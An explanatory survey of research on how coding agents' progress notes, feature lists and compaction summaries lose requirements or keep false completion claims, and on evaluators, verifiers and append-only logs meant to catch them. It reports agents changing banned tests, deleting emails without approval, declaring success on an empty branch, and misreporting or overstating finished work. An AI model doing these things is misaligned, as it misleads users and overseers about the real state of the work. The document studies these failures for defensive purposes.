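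These models are more than a year old. The altered tests were also wrong, so an agent that corrected one might have brought it closer to the written description. The cheating rates therefore measure how readily agents override an explicit ban, not how readily they weaken a correct requirement. Even a sensible correction can cause trouble if the agent doesn't report it, because the user never learns that the test and the description disagreed.

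In ordinary work, agents seem to remove tests much less often than they modify them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 performance fixes in which coding agents had changed test files. In 56 percent of the fixes, the agents added test cases without modifying existing ones. They modified existing cases without adding any in 25 percent, and did both in 19 percent. They removed tests in only three fixes.

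An agent can modify a test without weakening it. Most of the test files Codex modified were a single project's "golden files", which store the output a program should produce. Codex had regenerated them from the program's new output, which is correct if the output was supposed to change. Otherwise, the new golden files record a bug as the expected result, and the tests will pass despite it.

An agent can also follow a wrong test instead of a requirement that nobody has edited. In the mail system that Zeng and colleagues describe, Qwen 3.8 Max followed its own incorrect test for the MOVE command in IMAP, the protocol that mail programs use to manage messages on a server. The official standard, RFC 6851, puts the messages first and the destination mailbox second, but the agent reversed them.

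An ordinary mail program sends the arguments in the standard order, so it would probably have failed to move messages on this server. The benchmark's hidden tests could catch such a mistake because Zeng and colleagues based them on the same outside material as the instructions. In a project without such tests, an agent in a later session might run the earlier agent's test, see it pass and have no reason to open the standard.

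### Requirements lost through repeated summarizing

A requirement can also disappear without anyone choosing to change it. When a harness compacts a long session more than once, the model writes each new summary partly from the previous one. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to rules that appear only in the first message. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs and were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. The summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to record constraints that should persist.

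| Summary | Average number of the three rules missing |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The first summary lost about 31 percent of the rules. If every later one had lost the surviving rules at the same rate, almost nothing would have remained after ten:

`3 × (1 − 0.92/3)^10 ≈ 0.08`

On average, about one of the three rules remained. The losses varied partly by model. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average and never all three, whereas those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 on average and all three 80 percent of the time. A changing mix of models may also explain some of the rise, because the later averages come from the runs with the most compactions, and few runs reached 30.

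An agent reading such a summary can't tell that a rule is missing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors of this kind can't be detected from the compacted text alone.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, 35.9 percent of those about how to work, and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from the files what it is building, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may leave no trace there. A feature list has the same weakness, because its entries describe what the product should do.

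Losing a rule doesn't always change what an agent does. In the program-building tasks, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules could not have started it. The email experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence of harm. Agents deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait for approval. When the researchers restated the instruction after the same summaries, the number fell to 13. So the missing instruction accounted for much of the harm, but some agents disobeyed the instruction even when it was restated.

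The two papers' estimates of how often instructions survive differ widely. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions kept 81 percent of instructions. Wang and colleagues found an average of 17 percent in controlled tests, where they usually inserted one instruction at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens. They assembled many of these histories from unrelated conversations, and most of the summarizing models were small or openly available. Even with real instructions from GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6 percent. They raised retention above 90 percent in the controlled tests by extracting the instructions and storing them separately from the summary.

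The same thing can happen to a notes file when an agent rewrites it in place. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this "context collapse". In their example, a model kept a set of lessons for the AppWorld benchmark and rewrote the whole set after each task. At step 60 the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model achieved without notes.

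This is a single case, and the notes contained strategies rather than requirements. Still, one rewrite removed more than 99 percent of the text after 60 steps with no sign of a loss that large. Zhang and colleagues avoid full rewrites by dividing the notes into small items with identifiers. A model proposes changes to particular items, and ordinary software merges the changes into the file.

### When a requirement has to change

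Forbidding all changes to a specification would be a mistake. Prabaker and Wilson say that Anthropic's earlier feature lists, which had hundreds of entries, could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) warns of the opposite problem to silent editing, in which developers change the code but not the specification, and a later agent follows the outdated text. Tests also become obsolete, and *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark on keeping tests up to date, treats changing or deleting obsolete tests as part of the task.

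It matters who decides to change a requirement and whether the change is recorded. Some tasks in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues require an agent to alter behavior that an earlier step required. For example, when a Lua interpreter moves to version 5.3, some numeric results change because the language gained a separate integer type. The agent is authorized to make this change because the new version of the language requires it, and the hidden tests check for the new results. The mail agent had no such authority to reverse the arguments of MOVE.

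*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes keeping the specification under version control and reviewing changes to it like changes to code. If the specification and the code disagree, the developer or agent resolves the mismatch by redoing the code or amending the specification, "never by silent edits". In a practitioner template, walkinglabs likewise tells agents not to "silently change verification rules during implementation", which does not rule out changing them openly.

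An authorized revision to a feature list could keep the old wording and add the new wording, the reason for the change and the approver's name. It should also reset `passes` to "false", because the earlier test result applies only to the old requirement. A silent edit leaves only the new wording, possibly with a "true" that was recorded for the old requirement.

Approval only helps if people read what they approve. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found that most users of spec-driven development tools read specifications only in part or left the review to agents. It recommends that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, which define correct behavior, and that tools show changes to them as diffs, with the old and new wording side by side. A reviewer can then check one altered line instead of rereading 200 entries.

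An agent may have good reason to question an entry, particularly when another session wrote the list from a one-line request and the user never saw it. If nobody is available to decide, the agent can leave the entry unchanged and marked as failing, describe the conflict in the progress log, and work on another feature.

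## Why a false record survives into later sessions

Every session that reads a false entry could catch it by trying the feature, rerunning the test or looking at the code before relying on the note. The agent often sees no reason to check, because most of the information available to it came from the session that wrote the entry.

### The empty branch

A clear example is the agent that inherited a nearly completed checklist, ticked off the remaining steps and changed nothing. Jarmak took the story from a blog post, *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*. In Jarmak's retelling, the earlier attempt had made no changes either, but according to the post, it did much of the work, which then disappeared.

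The post's author ran agents with a tool called GZA, which gave each task its own worktree and told the agent not to commit code until the tests passed. The first agent finished most of its to-do list before it reached its turn limit. It had not written the tests yet, so it had committed nothing. GZA then deleted the worktree, as it did after every task, along with the only copy of the code.

When the author resumed the task, the new run started with a clean worktree, a branch with no changes, and the old to-do list with almost every step ticked. The agent postponed step 7, for reasons the author could not fully work out, ticked step 8, and reported success after seven turns. The author found out only after running a code review.

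The ticks were probably accurate when the first agent made them, but they became outdated when GZA deleted the code and nothing updated the list.

The ticked list suggested that the earlier steps were complete, the clean worktree suggested that nobody had left unfinished edits, and the resumed agent's context contained an account of progress. Jarmak points out that the agreement between these clues added no evidence, because they all came from the same failed attempt.

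Agreement among clues is useful evidence when the clues are independent. If three independent clues are each three times as likely when the code is on the branch as when it is missing, together they multiply the odds that it is there by 27.

In this case, the clues gave the later agent no added reason to believe that the code was on the branch, because they would have looked about the same if it were missing. GZA created a fresh worktree for each run, so the worktree would have been clean either way. The first agent ticked steps as it worked through them, not when it committed the code, so the list would have looked the same too. The account of progress came from the same run as the list, so it wasn't independent evidence. Comparing the branch with its starting commit would have revealed that the code was missing, because it would have shown no changes.

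### What the next session cannot see

GZA also destroyed the evidence that could have explained the failure. A resumed task kept its old ID, so the new run overwrote the first run's logs, start and end times, and turn count. The checklist survived, but nobody could see what had happened before the first agent stopped.

A milder version of this happens whenever a session ends. An agent testing the New Chat button might see an error message, decide that it is harmless and mark the feature as passing. The error message is lost with the context window, but the file still lists the feature's passing status as "true". Even if the harness keeps a transcript, the next agent has little reason to search it for that message.

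An entry without provenance doesn't help the agent decide what to check. If a list of 200 features contains five false passes, all 200 entries look alike, so the agent has no reason to doubt one more than another. Retesting the whole list at two minutes per feature would take almost seven hours.

In later sessions, agents write code that depends on the false entry. Suppose New Chat appears to work but saves each conversation in the wrong format. An agent that trusts the entry may then write the search and rename features to expect that format. Fixing the error then means repairing three features as well as changing the entry from "true" back to "false". This dependence may partly explain why agents in the Multi-step SWE benchmark passed so few of the steps that followed a failed one, although difficult projects could also produce that pattern.

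*SWE-Residual* (2026) tests how coding agents handle inherited work. Some agents start a task from a clean copy of the project, and others start from the files a previous agent left behind. Both groups get the same request, instructions, harness and budget. In the tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the inheriting agent finds the earlier changes as uncommitted edits, with no commit messages to explain them. It is free to discard everything and start again, but none of the agents in the recorded runs did.

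This is roughly the reverse of the GZA case, where the agent received notes without the code. Keeping inherited code may often be sensible, since half-finished work can save time. Also, an agent that kept one file and rewrote the rest would not count as having discarded everything. Still, the result suggests that agents treat inherited work as a starting point, even without evidence that it is sound. The inherited files also include any tests that the earlier agent wrote or changed, even wrong ones like Qwen 3.8 Max's test of the MOVE command.

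Agents repeat false entries in new notes. An agent that reads "true" beside every chat feature in a feature list may write "chat is finished" in the progress log and again in a commit message. The next session then finds three records that agree, but their agreement is little evidence that chat works, because the log entry and the commit message were both based on the feature list.

### Planted errors and natural ones

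Researchers have used two methods to study what happens after an error enters an agent's memory. Some plant an error and track it, as in Peng and colleagues' StateWise experiments, *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Others let agents make their own mistakes and track the results, as in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) and *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

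| Study | What the memory contains | Where the errors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Facts about a coding project, such as whether a branch is protected | The researchers change one record |
| Xiao and colleagues | Notes on a conversation, updated after each turn | The researchers insert one wrong answer, and the model writes it into its notes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Notes on conversations that include images | The model's own mistakes, and errors planted by the researchers |
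| Xiong and colleagues | The agent's past runs, which it uses as examples | The agent's own mistakes, with random noise added in one extra test |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's past runs and the rules it derived from them | The agent's own mistakes, with deliberately wrong rules in one extra test |
| Choi and colleagues | A summary that the agent rewrites as it works | The agent's own mistakes |

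A planted error makes cause and effect clearer, since the researchers know exactly what they changed. But they choose errors that matter to the task, so the results are weak evidence of how much damage a typical mistake does. None of these experiments follows a false mark in a feature list through a series of coding sessions. Peng and colleagues come closest, because they use coding tasks and records that persist from one task to the next.

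### What one wrong record does

Peng and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks with automatic checks of the outcome. In 125 of them the agent had to carry out an operation, and in the other 25 it had to recognize that it should stop. The researchers ran the tasks with one important record correct, wrong or missing, and kept the other records, the instructions and the starting files the same.

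| The record | Correct and safe outcomes, all tasks | Correct and safe outcomes, tasks that required an operation | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |

The wrong record lowered performance by 42 percentage points, and removing it recovered fewer than 7 of them, because the agent needed the fact and also did poorly without it. But unsafe actions were more than four times as common with the wrong record as with no record, because the wrong record gave the agent a specific reason to do something harmful, such as force-pushing to a branch it believed was unprotected.

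The percentages also imply that the agent stopped correctly in 24 or 25 of the 25 tasks where it should have stopped, whichever version of the record it had. Nearly all of the drop in success came from tasks where it had to act.

The result for removed records probably doesn't apply to completion marks. An agent has to manage without a project fact it has lost, but if it loses a "done" mark, it will usually test the feature or build it again. An empty checklist would have made the resumed GZA agent start over and repeat a lot of work, but the author considered that far better than declaring success on an empty branch. Deleting doubtful entries therefore makes more sense for completion marks than for facts.

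Simply telling the agent to look for itself did not help much. In a related comparison, again with 150 tasks and a wrong record in each, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh its information, but let it decide when and what to inspect. It did some refreshing in 105 tasks, yet only 42.0 percent of the tasks ended correctly and safely. An agent can look at the current state of a project and still miss the one fact that its plan depends on. (The researchers' own system, which finds and corrects such records before the agent acts, did much better.)

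They also ran 32 sequences of four tasks. Between tasks they reset the conversation and the files, so that only the stored records carried over.

| Records at the start of the sequence | First task correct and safe | Later tasks correct and safe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Corrupted | 0% | 1.0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

With corrupted records, the agent succeeded in 1 of 96 later tasks, despite having three further chances in each sequence to discover the error. But agents without any records did no better, so these tasks must have been nearly impossible without the right information. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong record persists, but it doesn't show that the error spreads, because resetting the files removed any faulty work from earlier tasks.

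Some evidence suggests that the same thing happens in ordinary work. The researchers examined 100 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, looking for cases where an agent kept using an old fact after contrary evidence had appeared, with a visible consequence. A language model proposed 60 such cases, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. The researchers call these 40 "candidates", and the sessions came mainly from one family of agents. Still, the agents in these cases apparently had access to the contrary evidence, which most agents lack when they resume from notes.

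### Agents that copy their own mistakes

In May 2025, Xiong and colleagues found that agents with a memory of their own work could get worse with experience. They tested agents, mostly running GPT-4o mini, that answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. Before each task, the agent retrieved its most similar past runs and used them as examples. The more similar a past task was to the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. If the agent copied a mistake and stored the result, it had two bad examples for the next similar task.

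The researchers compared four rules for deciding which runs to store:

| What the agent added to its starting examples | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that closely matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

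Storing every run was worse than storing none in all three settings, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. Storing only verified runs was best in all three. A separate test with the driving agent suggests that errors in the stored answers were responsible. The researchers kept the retrieved examples but replaced the agent's past answers with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored every run, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time.

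For hospital records, the language model's judgment was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The 31.4 percent is therefore surprising, because it means the agent's claim of completion was a useful filter. Yet the size of the memory and the agent's accuracy imply that more than half of the stored runs were wrong. A memory with many mistakes can evidently still help if it also contains enough good examples. False entries do more harm in a progress record, because an agent that reads a false "done" may skip the feature, however many of the other entries are true.

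Wang and colleagues describe a less direct way for an error to return, which they call "error reproduction". Their agents derived general rules from past runs. A wrong rule can lead to wrong actions, and the agent may later derive the same rule from the record of those actions in memory. Deleting the rule doesn't end the cycle, because the record remains. In a coding project, an agent could delete a mistaken note about a tool and then reach the same wrong conclusion from code that an earlier agent wrote based on the note.

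One experiment tested whether storing guidance harms an agent's later work. Agents wrote guidance for the task at hand, then either discarded it or stored it. Both groups kept accounts of past runs, so they could always work out the guidance again. After ten rounds of practice, the agents attempted new tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 percent of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7 percent when it stored it. Discarding also helped in the other three comparisons, but by much less for Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld (96.0 versus 92.7 percent).

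This shows that stored conclusions can do harm, but the evidence for the cycle is weaker. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if an earlier flagged rule had been in use during the runs they were drawn from. The largest difference was 55 points. However, an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the old and the new rules look harmful even if no error passed from one to the other.

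In the extra test with planted errors, an agent attempted 30 tasks in simulated apps. It succeeded in 40 percent with correct rules, 23 percent with no rules and 20 percent with wrong rules. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is about one task, which is too small to mean much. As in the coding tasks of Peng and colleagues, most of the loss came from lacking the right information.

### How long an error lasts

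Some errors fade without deliberate correction. Xiao and colleagues inserted a wrong answer at the third turn of a 15-turn conversation and compared the later turns with those of a version in which that answer was right. They tested two small chat models, with another model playing the user. The error raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies that contained it by 58 percentage points at the next turn, but by only 4 points twelve turns after the error. For OLMo3-7B, the increase fell from 64 points to 7.

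Part of this decline reflects a change of subject. The researchers also asked the models directly about the fact at each turn, and by that measure the error lasted longer, as it did in the stored notes. An agent's later messages could likewise stop mentioning a mistaken belief that is still in its notes, where it could affect the next relevant task.

The way the system stored its notes made a large difference to whether the error survived. The error gradually dropped out when the system merged each turn into a running set of notes, but it stayed when each turn was stored as a separate entry. A feature list also has separate entries, which agents are not supposed to rewrite, so a false one would probably stay too. Constant rewriting is not a good solution, though, because it also removes true information, such as the rules that vanish from compaction summaries.

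Rewriting doesn't reliably remove errors either. Choi and colleagues followed an agent, built on a small model, that rewrote a summary of its situation as it worked. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom and listed an unknown substance in a metal pot. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the location in its summary but kept listing the unknown substance, even after repeatedly observing that the pot was empty. The wrong location later reappeared. The claim about the pot became vague and finally disappeared, although the agent never corrected it.

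This episode shows that an agent can have the correction in its context and still copy the old claim into its next note. In a later session, an agent that found the location correct might conclude that the earlier agent had checked the whole summary. The researchers chose this episode after seeing it, so it does not show how common such behavior is.

Correcting a note does not undo what the error has already caused. In a further experiment by Xiao and colleagues, restoring the correct memory three turns after the planted error removed 70.2 percent of the remaining effect. Restoring only the conversation removed 27.5 percent, and restoring both removed 98.3 percent. The conversation mattered because the simulated user had started asking questions based on the wrong answer. In a coding project, the code written since the error has a similar role to the conversation and is harder to restore.

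Jiang and colleagues worked backward from wrong answers to the errors that caused them. Their system, built on a model with 4 billion parameters, gave 467 wrong answers about long conversations with text and images. They found the stage responsible for 394 of these by correcting one stage at a time until the answer was right.

| Where the failure began | Share of the 394 |
|---|---|
| Writing the note | 18% |
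| Updating the note | 10% |
| Finding the right note | 34% |
| Answering from the right notes | 38% |

Faulty notes accounted for 28 percent of the mistakes, so an agent with perfectly accurate notes could still have made most of them. When a note was wrong, the answer tended to look well supported because the model could cite the note as evidence. Checking the answer against the note would not have revealed the error, since the two agreed.

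The researchers also planted errors in a model's notes. Because any edit can change the model's later output by chance, they took the unusual precaution of repeating each test with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences. Of 267 answers that became wrong after a planted error, 209 became right again when the researchers restored the one missing or altered fact. Another 55 were due to chance or also occurred with the harmless edit, and 3 stayed wrong. Without this precaution, the researchers would have blamed about a fifth of the wrong answers on errors that had not caused them.

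Planted errors did the most harm when no other note contained the same fact. This suggests that feature lists may be especially vulnerable, since they usually have one entry per feature. A second, independent source, such as a saved test result, would let a later agent check the entry.

### How false entries accumulate

A simple model shows how much depends on later sessions catching errors. The numbers in it are an illustration, since nobody appears to have measured them for feature lists. Suppose each session adds one entry, which is false with probability p. Each later session catches any given false entry with probability d. An entry that is k sessions old is then false and still in the list with probability p(1 − d)^k. Adding this up over n sessions gives the expected number of false entries:

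`p(1 − (1 − d)^n) / d`

If sessions never catch anything, the expected number is simply pn. With p at 0.1, the results are:

| Chance of catching a false entry in each session | After 10 sessions | After 50 sessions | After 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Even a modest chance of catching errors stops the number of false entries from growing indefinitely. With a 20 percent chance, it levels off at about 0.5 per project, so roughly four projects in ten would contain at least one false entry at any time. Halving the rate at which false entries are written halves every number in the table. Raising the chance of catching them from 0 to 5 percent makes little difference in the first 10 sessions but removes nine tenths of the false entries by session 200.

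Agents working alone may be unlikely to correct a false record. Jarmak cites a finding by Tang and colleagues that 91.49 percent of the visible resolutions in the coding sessions they studied required an explicit correction from the user. That study looked for cases in which users had objected, so it would have missed errors that agents fixed on their own. But in an unattended run, no user would be there to make those corrections.

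The model is optimistic because it leaves out false entries that produce others. Suppose each false entry also produces a new one with probability r per session, for example because an agent copies it into a summary. The expected number then follows the same formula with d − r in place of d. If d is 0.2 and r is 0.1, the list settles at 1 false entry instead of 0.5. If r equals d, old errors disappear only as fast as they produce new ones, and the expected number after 50 sessions is 5, the same as if errors never multiplied and nobody caught any. If r is larger than d, growth accelerates.

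Some false entries are also harder to catch than others. A dead button is obvious to anyone who clicks it, while a feature that fails only for users with very long histories could go unnoticed for months. Suppose half of the false entries have a 38 percent chance of discovery in each session and the other half 2 percent. The average is still 20 percent, but the expected number of false entries remaining after 50 sessions rises from 0.5 to 1.7. More than nine in ten of those are the hard-to-catch kind, so finding that a few obvious features work reveals very little about the rest of the list.

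## Keeping false entries out when the notes are written

When an agent writes an entry, it usually still has the test output and error messages in its context. It loses most of them when the session ends, so an entry is easier to check right away than in a later session. Forbidding agents to edit the requirements in a feature list doesn't keep false entries out, because the agent still has to mark features as complete itself by changing "false" to "true".

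### Entries that include their evidence

Yang and colleagues recommend that a completion claim name the version it applies to, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. The agent that reported "All clean" on the strength of one filtered line from the code checker Biome did none of this. A better entry could look like this (the commit is invented):

| Part of the entry | As the agent reported it | With its evidence |
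|---|---|---|
| Claim | All clean | Biome ran on 236 files; the build and localization checks passed |
| Version | None | Commit 4f2a9c1 |
| Conditions | None | Output filtered to lines containing "Checked" |
| Supporting output | None | "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." |
| Not verified | None | Whether Biome reported errors; run it again without the filter |

The new entry contains a weaker claim about Biome but still lists the checks that passed. It also gives the next step, which would probably have exposed the formatting error that a later run found. An agent might notice the gap while filling in the last row and run Biome again before ending the session.

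An agent that claims almost nothing in its notes will avoid false entries, but the next session will have to repeat its work. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places when it had added only the supporting import for one of them, a chart button. A good correction keeps the claim for the other six places and marks the button as unfinished.

If each entry has to name the version that was tested, ordinary software can compare it with the delivered version, which would catch a common mistake. *AgentSWE* found that in four of the six contradicted reports on agents built from scratch, the builder vouched for code, or a path through it, that had never run in its final form.

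Evidence doesn't help if the test itself is wrong. The page-layout program that sized floats incorrectly had passed every public test, so its entry would have looked well supported. Full test output also takes up a lot of the next agent's context. Jarmak suggests saving it in files and keeping in the context only a pointer that stays valid after a restart. That would not have worked if the output was in the worktree that GZA deleted.

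Yang and colleagues propose their format but have not tested whether it changes what readers do. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) offers some indirect support. It links an agent's stored lessons to the runs that produced them, and reports that this reduces the harm memory does on tasks the agent could solve without memory. But those entries are general lessons, and the result may not hold for completion marks.

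### Facts recorded by software

An agent can leave out evidence or copy it incorrectly, so it makes sense for software to fill in some fields in its notes. In the structured notes tested in *Handoff Debt*, ordinary code fills in the facts about files and tests, and the agent adds its own account of the work. The agent can still misinterpret a failed test, but it can't record the failure as a pass in the fields the code fills in.

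The researchers took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted an agent running Qwen at up to three points in each: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 unfinished or recently finished pieces of work. A new agent then continued from the same files, either with no other information or with a record of the earlier session. They repeated this with three fairly small open-weight models as the new agent.

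| What the successor received besides the files | Reduction in steps | Reduction in prompt tokens | Change in share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log of the earlier session | 57–59% | 50–59% | +6.1 to +14.9 points |
| Free-form summary | 30–46% | 42–63% | +1.7 to +9.4 points |
| Structured notes | 20–44% | 42–60% | +1.1 to +10.5 points |

The ranges cover the three successor models. The reductions compare medians with those of agents that received only the files, and they don't count the resources used to write the notes. For both kinds of notes, the gain in solved tasks was statistically significant with only one of the three models, Devstral.

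This is good evidence that notes save work, but weak evidence for separating facts supplied by software from the agent's own account, because free-form summaries saved about as much. The researchers also did not count false statements in the notes. Results in individual cases were mixed. In one, only the structured notes led to a solution, because they identified the bug, the relevant test and the earlier agent's doubts about its partial fix. In another, the structured notes left the test status unclear, and the next agent failed a task that it solved when given the free-form summary.

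All the successors had instructions to treat the notes as history and verify important claims against the files. Some still trusted a mistaken interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach.

### A separate judge

Agents tend to judge their own work generously, so Anthropic used a separate agent to evaluate the work in its 2026 harness. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a generator builds the application one feature at a time. An evaluator then uses the running application through a browser and tests the server and database.

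Before each stage of work, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The generator and the evaluator revise this "contract" until they agree on what "done" means, and the generator writes code only after that. The evaluator scores the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its threshold, the stage fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

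Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on the request for a program for making video games:

| | One agent | Planner, generator and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Result | Game did not respond to input | Game playable, with rough edges |

The rough edges included a character that overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too large to jump past. But the evaluator had caught several broken features that an agent could easily have marked as done. For example, the rectangle tool was supposed to fill an area but placed tiles only at its start and end points. The code contained a function called `fillRectangle`, so an agent that only read the code might have concluded that the tool worked.

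The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, the larger harness cost over 20 times as much, and Anthropic describes only one run of each.

A later run, in which Opus 4.6 built a music production program, shows more clearly what the judging itself costs. The whole run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The evaluator's three rounds took about 25 minutes and cost $10.39, or 8 percent of the total cost. In the second round, it found that the audio recording button switched on and off but captured nothing from the microphone. Acting on the evaluator's findings took two more rounds of building and cost $42.77, about four times as much as the evaluation.

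Even after its instructions were revised several times to make it less lenient, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. It also couldn't hear the music, so it was a poor judge of how the songs sounded.

A fresh reviewer is not fully independent if it runs the same model and reads the same documents. Jarmak points out that it may share the author's training biases and repeat its assumptions. If a reviewer of the mail system had relied on the incorrect test for the MOVE command, it would have approved the reversed arguments. The contract has a similar weakness because an evaluator that shares the generator's misreading of the user's request will test for the wrong thing.

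A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of false entries, and their misses are unrelated. Only 4 percent of the false entries get past both. Now suppose that half of the false entries come from an error in a document that both reviewers trust, so neither catches them, while each reviewer still misses 20 percent of the rest:

`past one reviewer: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%`

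`past both: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 52%`

The second reviewer adds very little here. Giving the first one a better source, such as the official standard for the MOVE command, would help much more. Jarmak therefore recommends that a reviewer start from the acceptance criteria and the work, run named checks and try unusual cases. Asking the author to recheck its own work helps even less, as a developer in Tang and colleagues' study found when an agent rechecked its task and reported 10 of 10 items complete.

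### Completion granted by the system

A judge can't keep a false entry out if the agent is free to ignore its verdict. In the design that Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, describes, the agent's "done" is only a claim. Each task has a declared definition of done, and the agent submits evidence that it has met it. A verifier outside the agent's control checks this evidence and records the result in a receipt:

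`task t is complete only if V accepts E(t) against D(t)`

V is the verifier, E(t) is the current evidence for the task, and D(t) is the task's definition of done. For a feature list, this would mean only the harness could change "false" to "true".

Salas tested the idea on a simulated process for approving a new vendor, using Phi-4, a small language model. The model planned six tasks and reviewed its plan, which was correct in every run. But the evidence for one task, a data processing agreement, was missing. A workflow that accepted the agent's own claims closed the case as complete in all three runs. With receipts, the system left that task open and did not close the case in any of the three runs. In a second version, the agent could try once more, and the system closed the case after verifying a countersigned agreement. If every permitted retry fails, the system escalates the case.

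The three-out-of-three result is less impressive than it sounds, because Salas wrote the scenario, each set of three runs repeated it with the same plan, and the comparison workflow had no verifier that could reject a false claim. The test does show that reviewing a plan doesn't prevent false claims about carrying it out.

Writing a good definition of done may be harder than enforcing it. Salas also built a rule that decided whether a set of policy documents was complete enough to support a decision. On 12 complete sets that Salas had written, the rule raised no false alarms in 120 runs. On 30 sets that other agents had put together, it blocked all 30, including the 7 that were complete. After a repair, it still blocked 17 of 20 complete sets. A coding project could have the same problem if it required a browser test for every feature, including those that never appear on a screen.

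A verifier also needs a way to handle missing evidence. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which concerns evaluations of agents, gives no verdict on a claim unless there is enough evidence. It also requires a fixed list of the records that should exist, so that omissions are visible. Applied to 1,392 historical records, it reproduced the results of a manual audit. Jarmak similarly proposes a third status, "indeterminate", for cases where a test timed out or ran on the wrong version. The remedy is to repeat the test rather than reject the work.

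An agent given a correct receipt can still write an incorrect report. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) supplied coding agents with receipts, and all 122 verdicts they delivered were correct. However, 16 responses misreported facts, and another 11 went beyond their authorized scope. Having software copy a receipt into the progress record therefore seems safer than having an agent restate it.

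### Logs that keep failed attempts

In an append-only log, software adds new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Salas' system keeps such a log, so a failed receipt stays in the history after a later attempt succeeds. An agent corrects an entry by adding another. Yang and colleagues advise that a correction name the claim it revises, keep the supported part of the work, and state what remains to be done and which record would confirm it.

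Such a log shows how many attempts a pass required. Suppose a test passes by chance 10 percent of the time even though the code is faulty. An agent that runs it up to five times has a good chance of seeing at least one pass:

`1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%`

With an append-only log, the agent might see in its next session that a test failed four times and then passed on the same code, which is a reason to distrust the test. If the record holds only the latest result, the agent sees just the pass. Jarmak cites a study of Java projects in which developers reran 3.2 percent of automated builds, and 68 percent of those changed outcome on the same code. Developers presumably rerun the builds they already suspect, so the rate for all builds is probably much lower.

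A separate identifier for each attempt would also have preserved the first run's logs in the GZA case, where the resumed run overwrote them.

An append-only log keeps mistakes too, and it eventually becomes too long for an agent to read in full. Jarmak proposes leaving the original record unchanged and producing shorter notes from it, each linked to the events it is based on. If the notes are wrong, software can rebuild them from the record. Jarmak uses a system like this but has no comparative evidence that it works better than rewriting notes in place.

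*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) does compare ways of keeping an agent's lessons from past tasks:

| How the agent kept its experience | Score |
|---|---|
| Default, with rewriting of old entries | 43.2 |
| Adding entries only, with old ones visible to the model writing new ones | 50.0 |
| Adding and deleting entries, without rewriting | 64.0 |
| Adding entries only, with old ones hidden from the model writing new ones | 70.0 |
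| Original records of the tasks, without summaries | 76.6 |

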